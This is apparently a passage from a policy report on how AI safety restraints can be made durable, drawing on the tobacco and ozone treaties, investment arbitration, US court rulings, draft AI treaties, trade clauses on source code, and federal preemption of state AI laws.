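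With so few developers, even this narrow ban could become broad. A reviewer who has worked on models from all five leading companies couldn't join any of them. The regulator could assign each reviewer to one or two developers, leaving them free to join the others, but reviewers who spend years with the same company may come to see its problems the way its staff do.

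## Treaties that limit domestic lobbying: tobacco and the ozone layer

A legislature can repeal its own rules on funding, triggers or former officials. Repeal is harder if the country has also promised other governments to keep the rule, because the country would then have to break or leave a treaty. Two treaties have tested this against powerful industries. The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, but most have done little to meet that obligation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains no rule about lobbying, yet production of those chemicals has almost ended.

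### How a treaty changes politics at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes treaty-making as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home that have to accept the result. Putnam called the range of agreements that could win approval at home a government's win-set. Countries can agree on a treaty only where their win-sets overlap.

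A treaty can offer legislators a rule that also binds foreign competitors, which no domestic bill can. Suppose 40 of 100 US senators would vote for an AI restraint regardless, 35 would never vote for it, and 25 would support it only if Chinese developers faced the same limits. A purely domestic restraint would get 40 votes, and one that comes with a treaty would get 65. But the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. With all 100 present, this one would fall two votes short, and an industry would need only 34 senators to block any treaty. The United States signed the tobacco convention in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate.

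Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit of leading economies in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Each government was divided over its own concession. Putnam argued that the officials who already wanted these policies prevailed only because foreign governments were asking for them too.

In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explained why a government might want to limit its own power. When European states negotiated their human rights convention around 1950, long-established democracies such as Britain and Sweden resisted binding enforcement, while newer ones such as Italy and West Germany wanted it. Moravcsik argued that the newer democracies feared a return to dictatorship and accepted limits on themselves so that future governments would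 be bound too.

By this reasoning, a government should want an AI treaty most when it expects its successor to be friendlier to the industry. But an industry-friendly government can use a treaty to stop its successors from regulating, and some trade and investment agreements have this effect.

A treaty also gives a rule's defenders a text to cite. A health ministry can tell the finance ministry that a tobacco rule is an international obligation, not just a preference. Judges can also draw on the text, as the High Court in London did with the tobacco convention in 2016 when it rejected the industry's challenge to Britain's law on plain cigarette packets.

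Governments can still leave a treaty. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, each time on the president's decision alone. A treaty is harder to abandon if the legislature has also written its terms into domestic law, because a president can't repeal a law.

### What Article 5.3 requires

Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention, as WHO quotes it, requires countries to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", but only "in accordance with national law". This qualification accommodates countries whose laws give companies a right to be consulted. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, call the convention the only international public health treaty that explicitly aims to manage the risks posed by a specific industry.

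The article is one sentence long, and the details are in guidelines that the convention's members adopted unanimously in 2008, according to *Norms, rules and policy tools*. Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* quotes their starting principle, that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships, gifts and draft laws from the industry, and governments should give it no tax breaks. State-owned cigarette companies should be treated the same as private ones. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* adds that the measures should cover all branches of government, so a trade ministry has to follow them too.

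The guidelines carry less legal weight than the article. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that countries must take them into account to carry out the treaty in good faith. That seems right, but a country can do so without following them. The convention has no inspectors or penalties.

AI regulators could borrow the rules on open meetings and gifts without much difficulty, but the founding principle would work poorly for AI. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and health ministries have little to learn from the companies that make them. AI products, however, have large benefits, and a regulator that refused to talk to developers would probably write worse rules.

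### Whether governments have complied

By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization – Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, a study of 17 Indian states. That is more than half of the convention's 183 members, but the guidelines contain 34 detailed recommendations, so one measure is a very low standard. Gary Fooks and colleagues (2017) found that members had carried out only 16% of the recommendations, and just 6% of members had introduced more than half. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, which cites these figures, compared 30 countries and found weaker tobacco policies where the industry interfered more. The comparison can't show whether one caused the other, since a government that cares little about smoking may both welcome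 the industry and pass weak laws.

Campaign groups score governments on Article 5.3 every two years, with higher scores meaning more industry interference. According to STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate*, 46 of the 90 countries in the 2023 index had worse scores in 2025, and 34 had better ones. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) attributes the worse scores to factors including secretive meetings, industry donations and benefits granted to the industry. The scorers want stricter tobacco control, so their judgments are not neutral, but they have to support each score with evidence. The Philippines' score rose from 58 in 2021 to 70 in 2025, according to SunStar's *Health Justice says tobacco industry interference worsening* (2025).

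An industry shut out of one ministry can usually find another that wants the taxes or jobs it provides. In Bangladesh, the rules required picture warnings on the upper half of cigarette packets, but more than seven years later companies were still printing them on the lower half. *Tobacco industry interference to undermine the development and implementation of graphic health warnings in Bangladesh* found that the companies had benefited from close ties with a government body that had no formal role in the warnings. In Uganda, the obstacle was partly that other ministries left Article 5.3 to the health ministry, as the title of *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’* suggests.

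New Zealand fell from second place in the index to 53rd, according to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025), largely because it repealed a law that would have banned cigarette sales to anyone born after 2008. Parliament passed the law in 2022, and a new coalition repealed it in 2024, before the ban began. The tobacco convention couldn't prevent the repeal because it doesn't require such a ban. A treaty protects only the rules it contains, and those are usually rules that the more reluctant governments would accept.

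### The convention's effect on smoking

Smoking was already falling in much of the world before 2003, so researchers have to estimate whether it fell faster afterward. Two large studies reached different conclusions.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, without China |
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25; people aged 45 to 59 who had quit |
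| Overall result | No detectable change in the trend | 24 million fewer young smokers, 2 million more quitters |
| High-income countries | Smoking fell faster than predicted | Youth smoking fell more slowly than before |
| Poorer countries | Smoking was higher than predicted | Youth smoking fell faster than before |

In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) compared smoking trends before and after the convention was adopted in 2003. They also compared each country's actual smoking with a prediction based on its economy, politics and tobacco industry. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult elsewhere was smoking over 500 more. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, may explain much of the increase. Hoffman and colleagues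 also suggest that tobacco companies moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. If so, the convention may have shifted some of the harm to poorer countries.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, studied the ten years after each country ratified and estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers as a result. The uncertainty range runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be close to nothing. They excluded China because state-owned companies supply most of its cigarettes, but about a third of the world's smokers live there, and youth smoking in China rose after it joined the convention.

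Some of the disagreement comes from the different measures, since young people can give up smoking while older smokers buy more. Later figures fit Paraje's regional pattern better. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* reports that only Africa and South-East Asia will reach WHO's target of cutting smoking by 30% between 2010 and 2025, while forecasters expect a 17% cut in Europe.

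Nearly every country joined the convention within a few years, so there is no good comparison group. The clearest pattern in either study is that the yearly change in youth smoking improved by 2.1% on the earlier trend in the 23 countries where the tax share of the price rose by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 0.7% in the others. Governments that raised taxes this much were probably determined to reduce smoking anyway. The convention may well have helped them, but neither study shows that it made a reluctant government act.

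### Philip Morris against Australia and Uruguay

While most governments neglected Article 5.3, the tobacco industry tried to use investment treaties against those that acted. These treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration if, for example, the government seizes its property without compensation. Philip Morris argued that strict rules on cigarette packets amounted to seizure because they destroyed the value of its trademarks.

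Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packets, with no logos and with brand names in standard type. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and later that year the subsidiary brought a claim against Australia under the treaty. In December 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear it. They found that the company had reorganised mainly to sue over a dispute it could already foresee, which was an abuse of the treaty. They never decided whether plain packaging violated the company's rights.

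In the Uruguay case, the arbitrators did decide that question. The government had limited each cigarette brand to a single variety, because smokers tend to think "light" versions are safer, and had required health warnings on 80% of the packet. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 varieties and claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, where the company has its international headquarters. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. One of the three arbitrators dissented in part, because he thought the evidence for the single-variety rule was too weak.

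The tobacco convention helped Uruguay win. The tribunal reasoned that a small country doesn't have to run its own studies of every measure when it can rely on evidence other countries have gathered under the convention. Without the treaty, Uruguay's ministries might have made the same argument, but it would have been easier to dismiss.

Philip Morris lost both cases but still gained time. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would wait for the Australian dispute to end before requiring plain packaging, and its law took effect only in 2018. Uruguay could afford to fight partly because Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay the costs, and a government without such a donor might have settled.

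An AI developer could try the same method. If a country banned large training runs, a foreign company that had built a data centre there might claim compensation for the lost value. The Pacific trade agreement signed in 2018 lets its members block such claims over tobacco rules, and governments could negotiate a similar exception for AI.

### How the ozone treaty got stricter

The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the century. US producers had resisted regulation for years, but by 1986 a lawsuit was pushing the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) towards domestic limits. The industry's main lobby group accepted international limits instead, because domestic rules would have let European and Japanese producers take American companies' customers. DuPont,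 the largest producer, also expected to sell substitutes.

Members could then use the treaty's adjustment procedure to speed up the reductions for any chemical already on its list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. In practice they have always reached consensus. The new limits bind every member about six months after formal notice, including any that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them. Adding a new chemical still takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

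Because the Senate doesn't vote on adjustments, the industry loses one of its best opportunities to stop them, which is to rely on 34 friendly senators. A company instead has to persuade its government to hold out at an international meeting, in front of countries that want the stricter limit. Members brought the phase-out date for CFCs in rich countries forward to 2000, and then to 1996.

Trade limits discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members and exporting CFCs to them. A country that stayed out to help its CFC producers would have cut them off from most of their foreign customers.

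Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 covers their added cost of switching. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund, and a committee with equal numbers from richer and poorer countries decides how to spend it. China and India joined only after the members had agreed on the fund. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals.

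Restricting CFCs by treaty was easier than restraining AI would be. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and the largest producers could profit from selling them. Scientists could also measure the damage. A leading AI developer that had to stop training larger models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

Congress wrote the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, into US law in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The act defines the protocol to include later adjustments, as the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) explains. If the act and the protocol conflict, the stricter one applies. The US government therefore couldn't ignore the protocol without also breaking a domestic statute.

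An industry could still work around this, as happened with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries. In 1997 the treaty's members adjusted the protocol so that rich countries would stop producing and using the gas by 2005. The EPA had already planned to phase it out in the United States in 2001. Growers complained that competitors in Mexico could keep using it, and in 1998 Congress used the treaty to loosen the domestic rule, telling the EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's as it stood on 21 October that year. Because Congress fixed that date, a faster schedule adopted later would not have applied automatically in the United States.

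Under the protocol, members could also approve exemptions each year for "critical uses". The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The members couldn't agree at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held a special one in March 2004 and approved 8,942 tonnes, about 35% of what the country had used in 1991. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The members also decided that countries should allow new production only if their stocks were insufficient and they had taken every feasible step to reduce the need.

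The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes and let users without an exemption draw on companies' existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The EPA didn't reveal the size of the stocks because of a dispute over whether the figure was confidential, but evidence in the case suggested that they were at least as large as the entire exemption. The NRDC's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. An industry group joined the case on the EPA's side. Its law firm, Wiley Rein (2006), noted that the group's members produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States.

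In August 2006 the court ruled against the NRDC. It accepted that the group could sue, because the rule would probably give skin cancer to two to four of its nearly half a million members. But it held that the conditions the treaty's members had set were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or let other countries help amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. They imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, nobody would think that US law had changed.

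*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, observed that commentators were especially interested in this constitutional argument, but the court's holding was narrower. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the members' decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words. The court did not question adjustments, which Congress had expressly included in the act, although the worry about foreign lawmaking could apply to them too.

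| Change by the treaty's members | Does the US Senate have to approve it? | Enforceable in US courts? |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment, such as a new chemical | Yes | Yes, through the Clean Air Act |
| Adjustment, such as an earlier deadline | No | Yes, if Congress has included it in a statute |
| Decision, such as conditions on an exemption | No | No, after *NRDC v. EPA* |

The same court rejected a challenge to the EPA's 2007 exemptions in January 2008, according to Wiley Rein (2008). But the United States needed the other members' permission every year, and they approved smaller and smaller amounts, down to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year in which farmers got any. Diplomatic pressure ended the exemptions, but only 11 years after the deadline. Congress could have avoided much of the delay by writing the conditions for exemptions into the statute.

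### What the Council of Europe's AI convention requires of companies

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Countries outside the Council can also join the treaty, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three of the Council's members.

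Governments have to apply the convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government only has to "address" the risks. It can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The United States and several other countries wanted to leave companies out during the negotiations, and giving governments this choice was the compromise. A government that relies on voluntary guidelines could plausibly claim to comply.

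The convention also does little about the development of new models. It exempts national defence, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one. The convention has no trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's and no rule like Article 5.3.

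### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a far stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build AI much more capable than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what such an agreement could look like. The United States and China would lead it, but Scher and colleagues admit that neither currently has the political will.

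Several of its restraints would apply without anyone first deciding that a model is dangerous:

- Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal as soon as the agreement took effect.
- Within 120 days, countries would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. "Large" means more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025.
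- Any unauthorised AI development that broke the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended.

Officials would still have plenty of discretion. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing. The treaty's technical body could also permit runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Developers would then have a strong incentive to describe general-purpose models as medical. Companies would probably concentrate their lobbying on these exceptions, as growers did on critical uses of methyl bromide.

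The head of the technical body could lower the training limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. That council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the treaty from pressure to relax it. It does, because an industry would have to win over both governments to raise the limit, but it would need only one to keep the limit from being lowered for more than 30 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable AI over time. They propose to ban the research that reduces the computation needed, but such a ban would be much harder to check than a count of chips.

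*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, uses a different voting rule.

| Treaty | Who can tighten its limits | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, for listed chemicals | Two-thirds of members, with majorities of both richer and poorer countries | Just over a third of members, or half of either group |
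| Draft by Scher and colleagues | All members of the council | The United States or China alone |
| Draft in the book's companion | A majority of a 15-member council | Eight members, if all 15 vote |

The majority rule is harder for a single industry to block, but the United States and China are less likely to accept it because other countries could outvote them on their own companies' work.

Under the reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA*, an American judge probably couldn't enforce an international official's decision to lower a training limit. Congress would have to pass a statute that expressly adopts such changes, as it did for ozone adjustments, and a company could still challenge the statute as an unconstitutional transfer of power.

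Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the Paris agreement. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Other members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they belonged to the treaty. These threats would deter most countries, but it is less clear who would carry them out against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the main nuclear weapons treaty and kept its programme despite sanctions.

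### Trade clauses that protect source code

Some trade agreements already limit how governments may inspect software. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, a government can't require a company from another member country to give access to its software's source code, or the algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software there. The article's supporters wanted to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over trade secrets, a real problem, particularly in China. The Pacific trade agreement and several of the EU's recent trade deals contain similar clauses.

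Suppose Canada required every AI developer to submit its training code to a safety institute before releasing a model. A US developer could object that this makes access to the code a condition of sale. An exception in the article lets a regulator demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". An inquiry after an accident would clearly qualify. Canada could argue that each review before release is also a specific examination, but a routine check of every model looks more like a general condition. No ruling has settled the question.

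The clause wouldn't prevent all oversight. A regulator can test how a model behaves without seeing its code, and a model's parameters are numbers, which may not count as source code. The clause also protects only foreign companies, so it doesn't stop the United States from inspecting American developers. Only a government can bring a case under the clause, so a developer would have to persuade its own to do so. But a developer can cite the clause to legislators while they are drafting a bill, and a small country may drop an audit requirement to avoid a trade dispute with the United States.

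In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Business groups protested, but the text negotiators published in 2024 left out source code. The US decision did not affect agreements already in force, and a government that wants to change a clause in one of them needs the other members' consent.

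## What happens to restraints after they are enacted: erosion, repeal and federal preemption

Most AI restraints have no treaty behind them, so a later legislature can weaken or repeal them by an ordinary vote. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major US reforms for years after they passed to find out which survived. He chose reforms that served the general public against the interests of organised groups, as most AI restraints would. The reforms covered taxes, farm subsidies, pensions, health insurance for the elderly, government purchasing, airlines and acid rain.

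### Why some reforms last

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for the cut by closing loopholes. Both parties supported it, and the Senate passed its first version 97 to 3. But by 1993 Congress had raised the top rate to 39.6%, and by 2005 it had made more than 14,000 changes to the tax code, many of them new tax breaks. The reform took tax breaks away from particular industries but left in place their lobbyists and the congressional committees that could grant new breaks. Ordinary taxpayers had no reason to organise to defend a simpler tax code.

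Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress phased out these powers and closed the board at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, cheaper competitors entered the market, and passengers got used to lower fares. When several older airlines went bankrupt, some people wanted the old system back, but the board no longer existed and the surviving airlines had invested heavily in their new networks.

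In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and gave the plants tradable permits. A company that had bought cleaning equipment or saved permits would have lost money if Congress had repealed the cap. By 2007 emissions were below the level required for 2010. A few years after Patashnik's book, court rulings led regulators to impose separate limits on each state, which made the permits almost worthless. But the cleaning equipment remained in place, and emissions kept falling.

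Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they break up the old network of agencies, committees and lobbyists and give people a stake in the new arrangement. Steve Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) draws a similar lesson from Patashnik's book. One of the reforms the book covers is the 1990s overhaul of government purchasing, which Kelman led.

A handful of cases can't prove a general law, and two of the successes gave companies something valuable (freedom to compete in one case, tradable permits in the other), whereas an AI restraint mostly takes things away. Its burdens also arrive at once, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, another of Patashnik's cases, after about 17 months because wealthier old people had to pay for it before most of the benefits began.

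By this reasoning, a duty to hire auditors should last longer than a ban on large training runs. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Within a few years, audit firms will depend on that law for income, and developers that have paid for audits won't want competitors exempted. A ban creates few such supporters, apart from companies whose models are below the limit.

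### How long federal programmes survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that Congress cut, altered or ended them at high rates, and did so more often after party control of Congress changed. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the study found a 4% to 5% chance each year that a programme would change or end during its first decade. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programmes would change or end within ten years.

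These programmes mostly hand out money or services, so their recipients will defend them. A restraint may well be less durable. However, Jordan Ragusa, who studied repeals since the 1860s, argues in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* that a new majority finds it surprisingly difficult to repeal the other party's laws.

A law can survive and still lose its most important parts. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 its "ghosts". Some of them never took effect. The act scheduled a 40% tax on expensive health plans to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it twice and then repealed it in 2019. The act also created an independent board that had to propose cuts whenever Medicare's costs grew faster than a target, and the cuts would have taken effect unless Congress replaced them. The board had a statutory trigger and was insulated from politics, but nobody was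 ever appointed to it, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

Scheffler attributes the losses partly to trade-offs between getting a law passed and making it last. A distant start date wins votes because it postpones the costs, but it also means nobody has invested in the new system when opponents challenge the law again. Colorado and the EU both made this trade-off in their AI laws.

The sponsors of a federal AI bill argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a law will last only if both parties write it. Kysar's *The New Tax Legislative and Regulatory Process* (2020) offers some support, attributing ambiguities and instability in the 2017 tax law partly to the rushed, partisan way Congress passed it. But the 1986 tax reform had overwhelming support from both parties and still did not last.

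### Why a vote of the people does not stop Congress

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state constitutions and statutes, whether legislators or voters passed them. In 1994, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 187, which denied public services to illegal immigrants. A federal judge blocked most of it because immigration was a federal matter. Proposition 24's limit on amendments does not prevent Congress from overriding it either.

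Popular support can still make members of Congress reluctant to override a law, but it is weak protection. In 2006 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have overridden the food warnings required by Proposition 65, a California initiative on toxic chemicals, but the bill died in the Senate.

Preemption requires an act of Congress, a treaty, or an agency rule authorized by Congress. A president can't displace a state law by executive order alone.

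### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again that November. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and other members of Congress wrote to oppose putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill, and the final bill didn't contain one.

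President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

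The order's exception for child safety is narrow. It barred White House staff from proposing to preempt child safety laws when they drafted a bill for Congress, but it did not bar the Justice Department from challenging such laws in court.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Another moratorium | Left out |
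| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | In force |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Rewritten |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars new duties on developers in three areas | In committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state laws, but lets the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation when reported |

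The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would have "federalized". In return, the draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, which had been getting $15 million. But Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year, so the states would have given up their laws at once, while the funding depended on later votes.

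After criticism, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, bars new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not preempt general consumer law, protections for minors or rules for companies that use AI. Its preemption therefore covers exactly the subjects of the state laws on frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two committees.

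The Senate draft would give up the most state regulation in exchange for the strongest federal restraints. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. None of the state laws includes a power to halt a model. A federal law with that power could justify losing the state laws, but only if officials were willing to use it.

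### What the lawsuits have achieved

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined about two weeks later and argued that the act required and authorised discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. The governor signed the weaker replacement on 14 May.

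The suit had some effect even though no court had ruled. How much is unclear, because the governor already had doubts about the act.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The commission argues that when a state requires developers to alter truthful output, it forces them to deceive their customers. Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that Colorado had already repealed its law. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

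xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The state won this round largely on timing, so the ruling says little about whether similar laws violate free speech.

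The threats haven't stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws. States can also use older laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under general laws against deceptive trade practices. Such laws are harder to preempt, because Congress would have to exempt AI companies from rules that apply to every other business.

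### The position after the midterms

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences between state laws. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws.

Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto favours light regulation. Overriding a veto from Trump would take two-thirds of each house, so the most likely results are a compromise or no bill, in which case state laws survive.

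### The case for one national rule

Developers and their allies in Congress argue that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and would slow the United States in its competition with China. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists preventing a "patchwork" as one purpose of the bill. The concern has some basis, since Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025.

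The complaint that state laws differ is weak against the laws on frontier models, because the main duties in California and New York are nearly identical and fall only on the largest developers. A developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline. The complaint is stronger against laws on the use of AI, which vary more and affect far more companies.

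The argument about China also depends on the kind of law. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan would hardly slow them down. But if California alone banned large training runs, developers could move them to Texas or abroad, so a national rule or a treaty would be better.

States reply that Congress wants to remove their laws without putting anything comparable in their place. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the ten-year ban. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project similarly objected that the June 2026 draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

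Banking offers states some evidence about the effects of federal preemption. In 2004 the federal supervisor of national banks declared that state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks, and federal law did not replace the lost protection. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) compared national banks in states with and without such laws. They found that in states with the laws, national banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment after the declaration.

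### Similar laws in several large states

If California, New York and Illinois all impose the same duty, companies can't escape it by moving, and legislators from three large states have a reason to defend it. But this also makes companies more eager for a national law. Carmakers resisted federal exhaust limits until the mid-1960s, when California set its own limits and other states looked likely to follow. They then supported a single national standard, which Congress passed with an exception for California.

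Later, other states could copy California's stricter rules, and some carmakers designed their cars around them. When the first Trump administration tried to weaken the national limits in 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made a separate deal with California, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration. Investment had split the industry, much as Patashnik would predict. That split did not protect California's phase-out of petrol cars in 2025, when simple majorities in Congress revoked the permission for it.

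### A federal law that sets only a minimum

For more than 20 years, federal rules on the privacy of medical records have let stricter state rules stand. A clause that allows this keeps state legislators and attorneys general involved, and they defend their powers energetically.

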